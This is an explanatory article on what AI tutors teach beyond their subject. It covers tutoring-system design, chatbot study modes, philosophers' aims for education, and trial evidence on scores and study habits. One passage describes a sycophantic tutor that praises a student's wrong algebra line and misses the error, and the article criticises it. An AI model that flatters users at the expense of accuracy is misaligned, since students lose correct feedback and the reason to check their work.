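# What values and intellectual habits AI tutors should cultivate in students

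## What is an AI tutor, and what can it teach besides the subject?

An AI tutor is software that teaches by responding to a student's own work. A recorded lecture is not an AI tutor because it is the same for every viewer, and neither is an ordinary search engine, because it doesn't take into account what the student has already tried. In *Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Corbett, Koedinger and Anderson trace the idea to the early 1970s, when a few researchers tried to reproduce a human tutor with artificial intelligence. In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom estimated that personal tutoring raises achievement by as much as two standard deviations, which would move an average student past about 98 per cent of the class. The term "AI tutor" now also covers chatbots, which millions of students use for schoolwork.

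### How the software works

VanLehn's *The Behavior of Tutoring Systems* describes the older kind of tutor as two loops. The inner loop handles the steps within a problem, where a step is anything the student enters that moves the problem forward, such as a line of algebra. The outer loop chooses the next problem.

A student solving 3(x − 4) = 18 writes 3x − 4 = 18 as the next line. The 3 should multiply everything inside the brackets, giving 3x − 12 = 18 and then x = 10. The tutoring software first compares the student's line with the lines that would be correct at that point. It may also compare it with a list of common errors, which developers compile by watching students make mistakes, working out the causes and describing each error in a form the program can match. If the line matches "multiplied only the first term", the program can comment on that mistake. Otherwise it can only mark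 the line wrong and hint at a correct one.

Next the software picks a reply, usually by a fixed rule. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor, a high-school program that VanLehn described as the most widely used of its kind at the time, flags a wrong line at once and offers a hint after two wrong attempts in a row. Andes, a physics tutor, colours a wrong line red but gives a hint only when the student clicks a button. SQL-Tutor, which teaches database queries, gives no feedback until the student submits a whole answer.

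When the student finishes the problem, the outer loop takes over. The Algebra Cognitive Tutor estimates how well the student has mastered each small piece of knowledge, such as multiplying out a bracket, and might choose a next problem that needs many mastered pieces and only two new ones. According to *Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026), it keeps choosing problems until the student has mastered every piece. The estimate is a guess based on what appears on the screen. VanLehn describes a student who solves 3(x − 3) = 3 by writing just x = 4. The student may have multiplied out the bracket, divided both sides by 3, or tried 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, and the written line would be the same in each case.

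Researchers use the term *intelligent tutoring system* only for software with this kind of inner loop, which checks each step and gives hints that people wrote in advance. Simpler programs only mark the final answer. A *general-purpose chatbot*, such as ChatGPT in its ordinary setting, has no stored list of errors and no fixed order of problems. Its language model writes each reply from the conversation, so a student can ask about anything, in any words, and mostly gets what they literally asked for. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* calls this an "answer machine."

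A *teaching mode* is a setting that makes a chatbot guide students with questions and hints instead of supplying answers at once, either through extra instructions or through training of the model itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each launched one within about four months. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude for Education* (2025) gives "How would you approach this problem?" as a typical opening question in its Learning mode. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes guiding questions, hints and quizzes. Heymans (2025), in *Guided Learning in Gemini*, compares Google's version with the ordinary chatbot on a physics homework problem. The ordinary chatbot supplies the information at once, while Guided Learning starts by breaking the problem into steps. Other products were designed for teaching from the outset, such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo, which Bailey and Warner (2024) debate in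 *AI Tutors*.

Teaching modes resemble the inner loop much more than the outer one. In 2025 OpenAI still listed progress tracking across conversations as something it was exploring. Teaching modes are also easier to leave. According to OpenAI's help page *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, a student can normally switch study mode off in the middle of a conversation, although a school can require it in some accounts and a parent can schedule it for certain hours. OpenAI also warns there that the mode may sometimes give a direct answer.

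### Four replies to one mistake

A tutor could reply in several ways to the student who wrote 3x − 4 = 18, and the replies differ in what they give the student a reason to do.

The tutor could give the full solution: the 3 multiplies both terms, so 3x − 12 = 18, 3x = 30 and x = 10. This is clear and correct, and the student may well study it. But the student gets the solution whether or not they do, and would have got the same one by pasting in the question without attempting it, so the reply rewards asking early.

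An intelligent tutoring system would more likely give a *hint sequence*, help that comes in stages. VanLehn works through one for a near-identical slip, a student who turns 2 + 3x = 20 into 5x = 20. Adapted to the brackets, it might run:

1. The line turns red.
2. "You seem to have multiplied only the x by 3. Is that what the brackets mean?"
3. "A number in front of brackets multiplies every term inside them."
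4. "Here the 3 multiplies the x and also the 4."
5. "Enter 3x − 12 = 18."

The early hints point to the difficulty, the middle ones teach the rule, and the last, called the *bottom-out hint*, gives the answer to the step. After each hint the student can return to the problem or, as LearnLab's *Hint sequence* describes, click a button for more. A student who stops at the second hint and thinks is rewarded, but unfortunately so is one who clicks four times without reading. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a study of a geometry tutor in which students misused hints this way on 36 per cent of their actions, or 14 per cent if a burst of rapid clicks counts once. Researchers call this *gaming the system*. Some designers respond by deducting points for hints or by making the student wait for the last one.

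Or the tutor could ask for a check: "Solve your line for x, then put that number into the original equation. What do you get?" The student's line gives 3x = 22, so x = 22/3. Putting that into 3(x − 4) gives 10, but the answer should be 18. The student now knows that something is wrong without being told. This approach rewards checking. VanLehn points out that with immediate marking the software finds students' errors for them, and that delaying feedback until the end may prepare them better for working alone. But checking takes time and may be frustrating. Substitution shows that there is an error but not where it is, and a student who never learned the rule for brackets may get stuck.

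Finally, the tutor could praise the line and miss the error: "Great start, you've cleared the brackets! Now add 4 to both sides." The student gets 22/3 with the tutor's approval and will probably make the same mistake with the next pair of brackets. This is *sycophancy*, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. It rewards the student for writing something down and looking pleased with it, and removes any reason to check. The warmth itself does no harm, since a tutor can be just as friendly when marking a line wrong.

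Each of the four replies gives the student practice in a study habit without mentioning study habits. John Dewey, in *Experience & Education*, called this *collateral learning*: the lasting attitudes, likes and dislikes that pupils form while they study something else. He thought it often mattered more than the lesson, and that the most important attitude was the desire to go on learning. That is a philosopher's judgement rather than a finding, and a tutor's influence has limits. VanLehn remarks that students can probably find a way to abuse any form of help, however well designed, because in the end they control their own learning.

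### Habits, dispositions and values

These habits are easiest to see in the brackets problem. Writing a line, even a wrong one, before turning to the tutor is *trying before asking*. Putting 22/3 back into the equation is *checking*, and going back to the line after getting 10 instead of 18 is *persistence*. The student also needs some willingness to *admit error*, because blaming the substitution is easier.

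*Asking for help well* means avoiding both asking at every step and guessing repeatedly when a hint would help. Students are prone to both faults. *When Students Should Seek Help*, a study of students using a Cognitive Tutor, links avoiding help with poorer learning, most strongly on the first problems that practise a skill. This is a correlation, and weaker students may simply avoid help more.

A student would show *curiosity* by asking a question that the problem does not require, such as why the 3 must multiply the 4. The student could practice *disagreeing with an authority* when the tutor is wrong. Suppose the student divides both sides of 3(x − 4) = 18 by 3 and writes x − 4 = 6, which is correct, but the tutor's designers did not foresee that step. A program that treats every unfamiliar line as wrong, as the Algebra Cognitive Tutor does, would turn it red. A student who then tests x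 = 10, finds that it works and concludes that the tutor is mistaken has done something valuable, which the red line discourages. VanLehn argues that "incorrect" in such software means only that a step does not fit the tutor's current teaching goals, and that messages should not be presented as final. In Sherlock, a program that trained Air Force technicians, a trainee would read that an action saved time but raised costs, and that some experts would do something else.

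Schools have long wanted students to develop these habits. The New York State Education Department's *Standards for Mathematical Practice* ask students to persevere, check answers by a different method, criticise others' reasoning and judge when a tool will help.

A habit is what a student does, a disposition is what the student is inclined to do, and a value is what the student thinks is worth doing. Writers on education use these words loosely, and some prefer to talk of virtues, but a student can have one of the three without the others. For example, a student may habitually check answers by substituting them back into the equation only because the software requires it, and stop when it no longer does. *Beyond Abilities* (Perkins, Jay and Tishman, 1993) divides a disposition into an inclination, a sensitivity to the occasions that call for it, and the ability itself. On that account, a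 student may be able and willing to check by substitution and still hand in a wrong answer because it didn't occur to them to check. This gap is apparently common. Digital Promise's *How Pathways and Pedagogy Make Graduate Portraits More Powerful* quotes research from Project Zero, a Harvard centre that studies thinking, which found that learners often have such abilities without being disposed to use them.

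Values underlie these habits. Roll, Aleven and McLaren, in *The Help Tutor*, list beliefs that seem to drive bad help-seeking, including that only weak people ask for help and that a correct answer means the goal is reached. A student who holds the second belief has no reason to read the hints once the last one has given the answer to the step. Changing the buttons may change what that student does for now without changing the belief. Values can also conflict. The dispositions of a critical thinker that Hitchcock (2022) collects from the literature in *Supplement to Critical Thinking* include both independent-mindedness and respect for legitimate intellectual authority, and the student with the red line has to weigh one against the other.

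### How to read a trial

Experiments can test whether one reply teaches more than another. In *Assessing the Impact and Underlying Pathways of Sequenced AI feedback on Student Learning*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared something close to the first two replies. Their 199 participants, US college students recruited online, spent about half an hour on 13 practice tasks about combining words and pictures in teaching, with feedback written by GPT-5. One group got encouragement and hints first, and the answer with an explanation only if they still struggled. The other group got the answer and explanation straight away.

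Students were assigned to groups by chance, a method called *random assignment*. Without it, keen students might choose the hints, and a higher score would then reflect their keenness rather than the hints. The same doubt applies to any comparison between students who switch on a teaching mode and students who leave it off.

The score that matters comes from an *unassisted test*, which students take without the AI. A practice score measures what the student and the software produce together, so the student with the bracket error would get a perfect practice score by copying the full solution. On the test after practice, the hints-first group averaged 10.40 points out of 20 and the answer group averaged 11.24, adjusted for their scores on a test before practice.

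A gap of 0.84 points can't be interpreted without knowing how widely the scores spread. The *standard deviation* (SD) measures that spread, and researchers use it as a common unit across different tests. A gain of 0.1 SD moves an average student from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. Cao and colleagues' gap is roughly 0.3 SD in favour of giving the answer, enough to move an average student to about the 62nd percentile.

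Students took this test right after practising, and it repeated the questions from the first test. A *delayed* test, weeks later, would show what they had kept, and new kinds of problem would show *transfer*, which is applying what they learned to things they had not practised. People who favour making students struggle usually expect the benefit to appear later, so an immediate test could miss it, though it is equally possible that there is no benefit.

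Measuring habits is even harder. The hints-first students in this trial rated their feedback 0.45 standard deviations higher for supporting their independence, but then did worse when working alone. They also made three or more attempts on an average of 2.1 tasks, compared with 1.5 for the comparison group, which looks like persistence. But students who did that more often tended to score lower, and Cao and colleagues suspect that many of them were guessing. To find out whether a tutor has made students more persistent or more inclined to check answers, researchers would have to observe them on later work, without the tutor and when nobody requires the extra effort.

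## Why want more from a tutor than higher test scores?

Researchers can measure test scores far more easily than habits, so a school could buy whichever tutor raises scores most and leave habits such as curiosity and persistence to parents and teachers. This approach has better support than its critics usually acknowledge.

### The case for scores

In Reading Rockets' *Critical Thinking*, the psychologist Daniel Willingham argues that thinking depends on knowledge, so a student who knows little about a subject can't reason well about it, however willing. He describes a student who has learned in maths to estimate an answer before calculating it, but who calculates a compound's composition in the chemistry lab without noticing that the parts add up to more than 100 per cent.

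Willingham also describes an experiment in which people read four worked problems, one of them about buying vegetables for a garden. Later they were given a problem about a marching band with between 45 and 200 players: rows of 12, 8 or 3 always leave one player over, and rows of 5 come out even. Both problems can be solved using the least common multiple. (For 12, 8 and 3 it is 24, so the band has one more player than a multiple of 24, and the only such number in the range that divides by 5 is 145.) Only 19 per cent saw that the garden solution would work. When the experimenters told people that the problems were similar, 35 per cent solved the second one. "Look for the underlying structure" is good advice, but most people didn't know the mathematics well enough to follow it.

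E. D. Hirsch, an American literary scholar who turned to school reform, argues from the same premise that replacing definite content with vague aims is unfair because it hurts the poorest children most. Readers understand a newspaper article largely because they already know most of what its writer takes for granted. Children of educated parents pick up much of that knowledge at home, while other children get it at school or not at all. In *Why Knowledge Matters* (2016), Hirsch cites France, where achievement fell after a 1989 law loosened the national curriculum for primary schools, and fell furthest among the poorest children. France changed in other ways over the same years, so the curriculum may not be the whole cause.

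Vague aims are also hard to check. Nobody can easily disprove a company's promise that its tutor builds curiosity, but a district can test a promise of higher maths scores by giving the tutor to half its schools and testing all students in June. Promises that can be tested most help families who can't pay for a replacement if the tutor doesn't work.

The best-known evidence on whether higher scores help students later in life comes from studies of human teachers. Economists estimate a teacher's *value-added* by predicting each student's score from the previous year's score, family background and similar facts, then measuring how far that teacher's students beat the prediction on average. *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2014) linked the school records of a large American city to federal tax records and followed about a million children from grades 3 to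 8 into early adulthood. One year with a teacher whose value-added was one standard deviation above average raised a student's chance of being at college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, against an average of 37 per cent, and raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3 per cent. If that earnings gain lasts through a career, it comes to about $39,000, or $7,000 in present value at age 12. The gain per child is small, but Chetty and colleagues estimate that replacing a teacher in the bottom 5 per cent with an average one would add about $250,000 to the lifetime income of each class.

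Better teachers might get better-off students, so Chetty and colleagues tried a second design based on staff turnover. When a strong fourth-grade teacher moves to another school, the next year's fourth grade gets weaker teaching than the last one did, while the families in the neighbourhood stay much the same. Comparing successive year groups gave an effect on college attendance of 0.86 points, nearly identical to the first estimate. The turnover design was too imprecise to give a useful estimate for earnings, so the earnings figure depends on the statistical controls in the comparison between classrooms. The economist Jesse Rothstein objected that changes in staff went together with changes in students' earlier scores, which would undermine the turnover design too. The study's website, *The Long-Term Impacts of Teachers* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2021), lists replies to Rothstein and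 a discussion of the American Statistical Association's statement on value-added.

Even taken at face value, these results are stronger evidence that scores indicate something valuable than that raising scores by any means will have the same effect. A good teacher's effect on test scores fades rapidly over the next few grades, yet the benefit reappears in adult earnings, so the later tests did not measure whatever lasted. A good teacher does many things besides raising scores, and software that raised scores by the same amount might do none of them.

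### What good teachers do that tests miss

Jackson studied skills that test scores miss, using the school records of about 574,000 ninth-graders in North Carolina. He reported the results in *What Do Test Scores Miss?* (2018) and, for general readers, in *The Full Measure of a Teacher* (2019). He combined each student's absences, suspensions, grades and progress to tenth grade into a "behaviour index", which he treats as a rough sign of skills such as motivation and self-restraint. Students one standard deviation higher on the index were 15.8 percentage points more likely to finish high school on time, compared with 1.9 points for students one standard deviation higher on test scores.

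Those are only correlations, so Jackson then estimated each teacher's value-added twice, once for test scores and once for the index. He judged each teacher by results from other years, to keep the luck of one particular class out of the estimate. Having a teacher one standard deviation better at raising scores made a student 0.12 percentage points more likely to graduate on time, while having one who was one standard deviation better at improving behaviour made a student 1.46 points more likely to do so. These were often different teachers. Among the third who were worst at improving behaviour, nearly 40 per cent were above average at raising scores.

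Backes, Cowan and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure a Teacher*, repeated the exercise in Massachusetts and followed students into college. The table shows the change, in percentage points, associated with having a teacher one standard deviation better on each measure. Figures below 0.2 are not distinguishable from zero.

| Student's later outcome | Teacher better at raising test scores | Teacher better at improving attendance, behaviour and grades |
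|---|---|---|
| Graduates from high school | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| Enrols in any college | 0.15 | 1.10 |
| Enrols in a four-year college | 0.11 | 0.83 |
| Enrols in a selective college | 0.40 | 0.06 |

In Kappan's *Measuring the quality of the teacher workforce*, several of the same researchers report that low-achieving students gain most from teachers who are strong on the non-test measure, while high achievers' access to selective colleges improves most with teachers who raise scores. That complicates Hirsch's argument about fairness, though low-achieving students and poor students are not the same group. *The Effects of Teacher Quality* (Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov, 2021) matched school records to arrest records and found that teachers who improved attendance and reduced suspensions also reduced students' later arrests, but a teacher's effect on test scores was unrelated to arrests.

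The non-test results also have weaknesses. When Backes and colleagues tried the turnover design, the estimates in the right-hand column became too imprecise to distinguish from zero. When they used an index of grades alone, the effect on graduation nearly vanished, which suggests that it comes mostly from attendance and conduct and very little from generous marking. It is also unclear how much of this applies to software, since a fourteen-year-old may well come to school because of a particular teacher but is unlikely to come for a program's hints.

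Effort and reasoning are closer to a tutor's work. *Teacher Effects on Complex Cognitive Skills and Social-Emotional Competencies* (Kraft, 2017) uses an experiment in six large US school districts. Principals drew up class lists as alike as possible, and researchers randomly assigned the lists to teachers. The analysis covers 4,151 fourth- and fifth-graders and their 236 teachers. Besides the state tests, the pupils took a maths test of four or five long problems that required them to justify their thinking, and a reading test of nine open questions about one passage. They also answered a questionnaire about their effort in class, their perseverance and whether they believed ability can grow.

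In maths, the teachers who raised state scores mostly raised scores on the long problems too. The correlation was 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation, which supports the defenders of tests. In reading it was only 0.25. Teachers' effects on effort, perseverance and beliefs about ability correlated only weakly with their effects on state scores, at 0.22 or less. The true correlations are probably stronger, because a single class gives a noisy estimate of a teacher's effects and the measures of effort are pupils' own reports. Unlike Jackson, Kraft couldn't follow the pupils into later life.

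### When the score becomes the target

In 1976 the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed what is now known as *Campbell's law*: the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it measures. An earlier experiment in Texarkana is an example relevant to tutors. Private contractors used special teaching machines in schools to help pupils who had fallen behind, and the schools were to pay the contractors according to each pupil's gain on a test. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test. When an outside evaluator discovered this, the contractors protested that everyone had agreed to aim for a higher score on that test.

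Most distortion is less blatant. Brian Jacob's 2005 study examined a Chicago policy that attached serious consequences to test scores for pupils and schools. Scores on the district's test rose sharply, but the younger pupils did no better on a state test that had no consequences. What teachers practise also depends on what the test contains. Kraft cites a review of tests from 17 states with a reputation for rigour, in which 98 per cent of the maths questions and 78 per cent of the reading questions required only recall or basic skills. Ravitch (2012), a historian of education, blames Campbell's law for cheating, a narrower curriculum and teaching to the test.

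Campbell himself thought that achievement tests could be useful when teachers were teaching normally and aiming at general competence. A commentary from the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, argues that opponents of testing quote only half his message, since he also held that measurement was essential and that people could limit the distortion. Chetty and colleagues similarly caution that value-added is useful for evaluating teachers only if its link with later outcomes doesn't weaken much once the evaluations begin.

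Campbell's law is an argument against relying on any single number, and measures of habits are easier to corrupt than examinations. Jackson warns that a school under pressure could improve his behaviour index by inflating grades or failing to report misconduct. A company paid for "persistence" could count attempts, which students can inflate by guessing, as some students in the trial by Cao and colleagues seem to have done. A district that wants to know whether a tutor works would do better to use a test that the tutor's developer has never seen.

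### What else is education for?

In all these studies, attendance and effort matter because of what they lead to. Several philosophers think some things tests miss would be worth teaching even if they didn't lead to a degree or a pay rise.

Harvey Siegel's *Educating Reason* (1988) is the standard defence of critical thinking as an aim of education. For Siegel, a critical thinker can assess reasons and is also moved by them. His main argument for teaching this comes from Kant's principle that we must treat people as ends and never merely as means. A teacher who wants a student to believe something must therefore give reasons and answer the student's questions seriously. In the earlier example, a student correctly divides 3(x − 4) = 18 by 3 and sees the line turn red. On Siegel's account, a tutor that gives no reason and allows no challenge fails to respect that student, whatever the student's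 test scores. Because this argument doesn't make a prediction, no trial could refute it, but a school also can't use it to decide how many hours to spend on discussion and how many on fractions.

Jason Baehr is more interested in the kind of person the student becomes. He wants schools to cultivate *intellectual virtues* such as curiosity, carefulness, open-mindedness and intellectual courage, which he thinks grow out of caring about truth and understanding, and he helped found a charter school in California on this idea. By his standard, a student who checks answers only because the software requires it has the habit but not the virtue. Duncan Pritchard thinks education should develop the student's own ability to find things out. A student who copies x = 10 from a reliable tutor may well know the answer, but getting it right is mostly the tutor's achievement. Pritchard accepts that technology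 can become part of a student's ability if the student learns to use it with judgement. Mark Alfano challenges both views, arguing that whether people think carefully depends so heavily on mood and circumstance that stable intellectual virtues may be rare. If he is right, a tutor would do better to arrange good circumstances than to try to build character.

Harry Brighouse argues that people flourish only in lives that suit them. Parents can't know in advance which life will suit their child, so every child needs the knowledge and reasoning to examine the life they were brought up in and to consider others. He wants schools to make an autonomous life possible without pushing anyone into it, and an adult who has learned to think independently may still choose to follow a tradition. His view puts less weight than Siegel's on producing constant questioners, and a good deal of weight on ordinary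 knowledge, including knowledge of how other people live.

Amy Gutmann argues in *Democratic Education* (1987) that citizens who govern together must be able to deliberate about the kind of society they will pass on, and she ranks preparing students for this above the other purposes of public schooling. She also argues that every child should learn enough to participate effectively in politics, and that inequalities in schooling are tolerable only above that minimum. Reading and maths tests can help identify students who fall below it, but they don't measure whether a student will listen to an opponent or change position in response to a better argument.

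Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) link students' autonomy to democracy in *AI in Education Beyond Learning Outcomes*. They argue that students who let a chatbot do their reasoning get less practice and come to trust it too much, and so become less able to spot misinformation as citizens. The early steps of this argument have some support, mostly from correlations between heavy AI use and weaker critical thinking. The last step, that relying on chatbots for homework weakens democracy, is a conjecture.

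### Can anyone teach thinking apart from content?

Willingham's argument about knowledge is also an objection to the philosophers. American schools have already tried to teach thinking as a general skill. By 1990 most states had some initiative to do so, and one programme, Tactics for Thinking, had sold 70,000 teacher guides. Willingham concludes that such programmes did little, because thinking is not a skill like riding a bicycle, which can be used on any road once learned. If he is right, a tutor designed to make students "critical thinkers" is trying to teach a general skill that doesn't exist, and is taking up time they could have spent learning history.

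The objection is strong against lessons that teach thinking apart from any subject. But a tutor is always teaching some subject, and none of these philosophers needs a skill that is independent of content, since a reason is always a reason for believing some particular thing. According to its official summary, *How to teach critical thinking* (Willingham, 2019) reports plenty of evidence for teaching specific thinking skills explicitly, and mixed evidence on whether they carry over to new problems. KQED MindShift reports that Willingham recommends teaching small skills subject by subject. History students should learn to ask who wrote a document and whether other sources agree with it, a skill that is not much use in physics. In another experiment he describes, children in the second to fourth grades learned to change only one thing at a time when comparing springs, and seven months later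 they could still do it with different materials and a different experimenter.

Willingham even gives the defenders of dispositions some support. He thinks teaching critical thinking is mostly about getting students to use the right way of thinking at the right moment, and only in small part about showing them new ways to think. This is close to what Perkins and colleagues call sensitivity to the occasion. A tutor that asks a student solving equations "does that number fit the original equation?" gives practice in this while teaching algebra.

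### What the two sides disagree about

Willingham remarks that people disagree about much of what schools should teach but not about the importance of critical thinking. Most defenders of test scores also want curious students, and most of their critics also want students who can do algebra. Students with higher scores tend to do better in other ways too. Among the Massachusetts students, test scores had a correlation of 0.58 with the index of attendance, behaviour and grades, or 0.33 without the grades. But the correlation between teachers' effects on scores and their effects on the index was only 0.10, so a teacher, or presumably a tutor, can improve one without improving the other.

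So schools sometimes have to choose, and then the weight they give each outcome matters. Brighouse, the economists Helen Ladd and Susanna Loeb, and the political theorist Adam Swift argue in *Educational Goods* (2018) that people making these decisions should say openly which outcomes they value and how much, and only then turn to the evidence. The Massachusetts table shows why the weights can differ between schools. A school whose students nearly all go on to college anyway has reason to care most about the left-hand column, while a school where a fifth of the students never graduate has reason to care most about the right.

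In Cao and colleagues' trial, immediate answers led to better scores, while hints led to a stronger feeling of independence. A designer who cares mainly about scores would choose immediate answers without much hesitation, since the gain is real and the independence is a feeling reported on a questionnaire. A critic could still prefer hints, but only by supposing that the feeling would lead to better work later, and the trial gives no evidence of that. The effect on scores was so much larger than the effect on independence that even someone who valued independence quite heavily would make the same choice. They could easily choose differently if the loss in scores were a tenth as large and the students given hints went on to check their work unprompted the following year.

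If, as Siegel argues, students have a right to reasons, then a tutor that raised scores by discouraging questions would wrong them, and no gain on the test would make up for it. Such cases are probably uncommon, because giving reasons is usually a good way to teach. More often, people who want something besides higher scores are asking a school to accept a small measured loss now for a benefit that nobody has measured yet, and it's fair to ask them for evidence. Schools may already have some of it, since they were recording absences and suspensions long before Jackson used them to judge teachers.

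## What did tutoring software before chatbots do for scores and study habits?

Intelligent tutoring systems log every line a student enters, every hint the student opens and the time between these actions. Schools were using them more than thirty years before chatbots arrived, so researchers can compare the software's effects on test scores with its effects on how students worked.

### How close does the software come to a human tutor?

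People who built tutoring software aimed to match Bloom's estimate that personal tutoring raises scores by two standard deviations (SD). The estimate comes from two dissertations by his students. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, point out that the tutored pupils in both dissertations also followed a special mastery programme, which raised scores by 1.2 SD without tutors, and that the tutors added the other 0.8 SD.

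VanLehn's 2011 review found that, compared with no tutoring, software that marks only the final answer had a benefit of 0.31 SD, software that checks each step 0.76, and human tutoring 0.79. VanLehn (2012) describes a common belief that tutoring works better the more often tutor and student interact, with benefits of about 0.3, 1 and 2 SD for the same three kinds of tutoring. The review supports this only in part, because checking each step more than doubled the benefit but human tutors added almost nothing beyond that.

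Some newer programs also questioned students about the reasoning behind each step. In VanLehn's figures they did worse than the step-checkers, at 0.40 SD. Kulik and Fletcher attribute the low figure to the comparison groups. In several of those studies, the comparison students read text taken from the tutor's own dialogues or watched recordings of someone else's tutoring, and they learned a good deal. When compared with ordinary teaching, the newer programs did about as well as the step-checkers.

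Kulik and Fletcher reviewed 50 controlled evaluations of tutoring software. Students who used the software outscored students in ordinary classes in 46 of them, and the median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to the 75th percentile.

### Why the choice of test matters

That figure depends heavily on who wrote the test. The average gain was 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used a locally written test, usually designed to fit the course, but only 0.13 SD in the nine that used a standardized test.

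Kulik and Fletcher think local and standardized tests are both informative and want evaluations to include both where possible. Some evaluators prefer local tests because these are more likely to measure what the software was trying to teach. In a Pittsburgh study from the 1990s, an early version of Cognitive Tutor raised scores by 0.99 SD on local tests of problem-solving and by 0.36 SD on standardized multiple-choice tests. Evaluators who prefer local tests would say the tutor taught problem-solving, which the multiple-choice tests mostly didn't measure. Kulik and Fletcher excluded any evaluation whose test reused questions from the teaching materials.

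People who prefer standardized tests reply that a developer or an enthusiast may have written the local test. Also, the evaluations with standardized tests were mostly large trials in ordinary schools, while those with local tests were mostly small, so some of the gap in results may come from how well the schools used the software.

A trial in Baltimore County is evidence against the idea that a poor match between course and test explains the small gains. Eight high schools compared Cognitive Tutor Geometry with the usual course, and each teacher taught one class with each. Students took the district's own geometry exam. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Cognitive Tutor* (2016), a US government review of the research, reports that the software's publisher rated 80 per cent of the multiple-choice questions as thoroughly covered by its course. Students who used the software still scored about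 0.2 SD lower than those in the usual course.

Small gains on broad tests could also mean that students learned to solve the tutor's problems in the format it used but did not transfer the skill to anything else. To judge whether a school's students are getting better at mathematics, I would put more weight on the standardized test results.

### The trial in 147 schools

The largest test of a tutoring system began in 2007 with about $6 million from the US government. Researchers at RAND, a research organisation, matched 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states into similar pairs. They chose one school in each pair at random to switch to Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, while the other kept its usual textbook. The switch involved much more than new software. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), classes worked with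 the teacher three days a week, largely on group problems, and with the software on the other two. Teachers got four days of training.

In the study's first year, high-school students who used Cognitive Tutor Algebra I scored 0.06 SD lower than those who didn't, a difference well within chance. In the second year, new students at the same schools who used it scored about 0.2 SD higher. *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary from the study's funder, the Institute of Education Sciences, reports a similar second-year gain in the middle schools, but there were fewer students, so the gain could have been chance.

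Even the high-school gain is less certain than it looks. Its p-value was 0.04, so a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 25 if the course had no effect. The What Works Clearinghouse requires a p-value below 0.025 when a trial has two chances to succeed, so it doesn't count the result as statistically significant, and it puts the average effect over both years at 0.08 SD. However, the researchers had split the years because they expected teachers to do better with a year's experience, so they did not simply pick the better one.

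More practice does not explain the second-year results, at least in the 18 high schools with good records. Israni, Sales and Pane (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, found that the median student's time on the software fell from 33 hours in the first year to 24 in the second, and the median number of problems worked fell from 309 to 228.

In the second year, teachers much more often overrode the software's main rule, that a student must master a topic before moving on. Some were helping stragglers catch up, some were letting students skip easy material, and some needed to cover a topic before the state exam. Israni and colleagues estimate that moving a student on early probably lowered that student's score, though the effect varied a lot between classrooms. Even so, the course did better that year. Perhaps teachers had learned which students needed the software. The Christensen Institute,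 a think tank that writes about schools, noted that the researchers reached no firm conclusion about the difference between the years.

Smaller studies show more directly how much the results depend on the classroom. Kulik and Fletcher describe a geometry tutor that raised scores by 0.96 SD with a teacher who had used it before and lowered them by 0.23 SD with two who had not. The two new users treated it as a substitute teacher and graded papers while the students worked. The experienced teacher walked around the room, helped students who were stuck and gave the others harder questions. Across the four studies that allow such a comparison, the median effect was 0.44 SD where the software was used well and zero where it was not. Four is a small number of studies, and none was designed to vary the quality of use.

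### Homework in Maine and North Carolina

ASSISTments, a free program from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, requires much less of a school. Teachers assign problems, often from the textbook they already use. Students do them online at home, see immediately whether each answer is right, and can ask for hints on some problems. The next morning, the teacher has a report showing which problems the class got wrong and can spend the lesson on those.

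Jeremy Roschelle and colleagues tested ASSISTments in Maine, where the state gave every seventh-grader a laptop to take home. They randomly assigned 43 schools with 2,850 students either to use the software and its teacher training or to continue their usual homework. On a standardized test at the end of the year, the ASSISTments students scored 0.18 SD higher, and students who had started out weak in maths gained most.

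Mingyu Feng and colleagues then repeated the trial in 63 North Carolina schools. The pandemic closed the schools before students could take the final test, so the researchers used the state exam the students took a year later, in eighth grade. The gain was 0.10 SD, smaller than in Maine. It may still be the more impressive result, because the students had by then been away from the program for a year, many of them learning from home.

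| Trial | Students analysed | Effect on a broad test (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, high schools, first year | 5,328 | −0.06 |
| Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, high schools, second year | 5,738 | +0.21 |
| Cognitive Tutor Geometry, Baltimore County | 669 | −0.19 |
| ASSISTments, Maine | 2,850 | +0.18 |
| ASSISTments, North Carolina, one year later | about 6,000 | +0.10 |

In most experiments, maths practice software raised scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, according to Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026). They think the gains are limited because students don't use the software enough, a problem that chatbots share. Gains of that size are worthwhile from a low-cost program, but they are far below two standard deviations.

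In several of these trials, students also answered questions about their confidence or their attitude to maths. The What Works Clearinghouse leaves those answers out of its ratings, so a district that consults it learns nothing about them.

### What students did with the hints

In 2000, Vincent Aleven and Kenneth Koedinger used a geometry tutor's logs to study how students used its hints. Students who opened a hint sequence went on to the last hint more than 80 per cent of the time, and they often spent only a second or so on the hints before it, too little time to read them. Many of the same students made repeated errors on other steps without asking for help. Cao and colleagues cite this study and a later one as evidence that students who jump to the last hint learn less.

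Some of those students may have been using the answer sensibly. Benjamin Shih, Koedinger and Richard Scheines later studied how long students paused after seeing a bottom-out hint, and found that those who paused longer tended to learn more. A student who clicks straight to "3x − 12 = 18" and then works out where the 12 came from is using the answer as a worked example, but looks the same in a count of clicks as a student who types it in and moves on.

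In 2004, Ryan Baker and colleagues studied how students game tutoring software by observing 70 middle-school students in class as they used a tutor on scatterplots. Observers watched each student in turn for about 20 seconds, from the corner of the eye so that nobody would notice, and recorded whether the student was working, chatting, doing nothing or gaming the system, for instance by typing in one number after another until the software accepted one.

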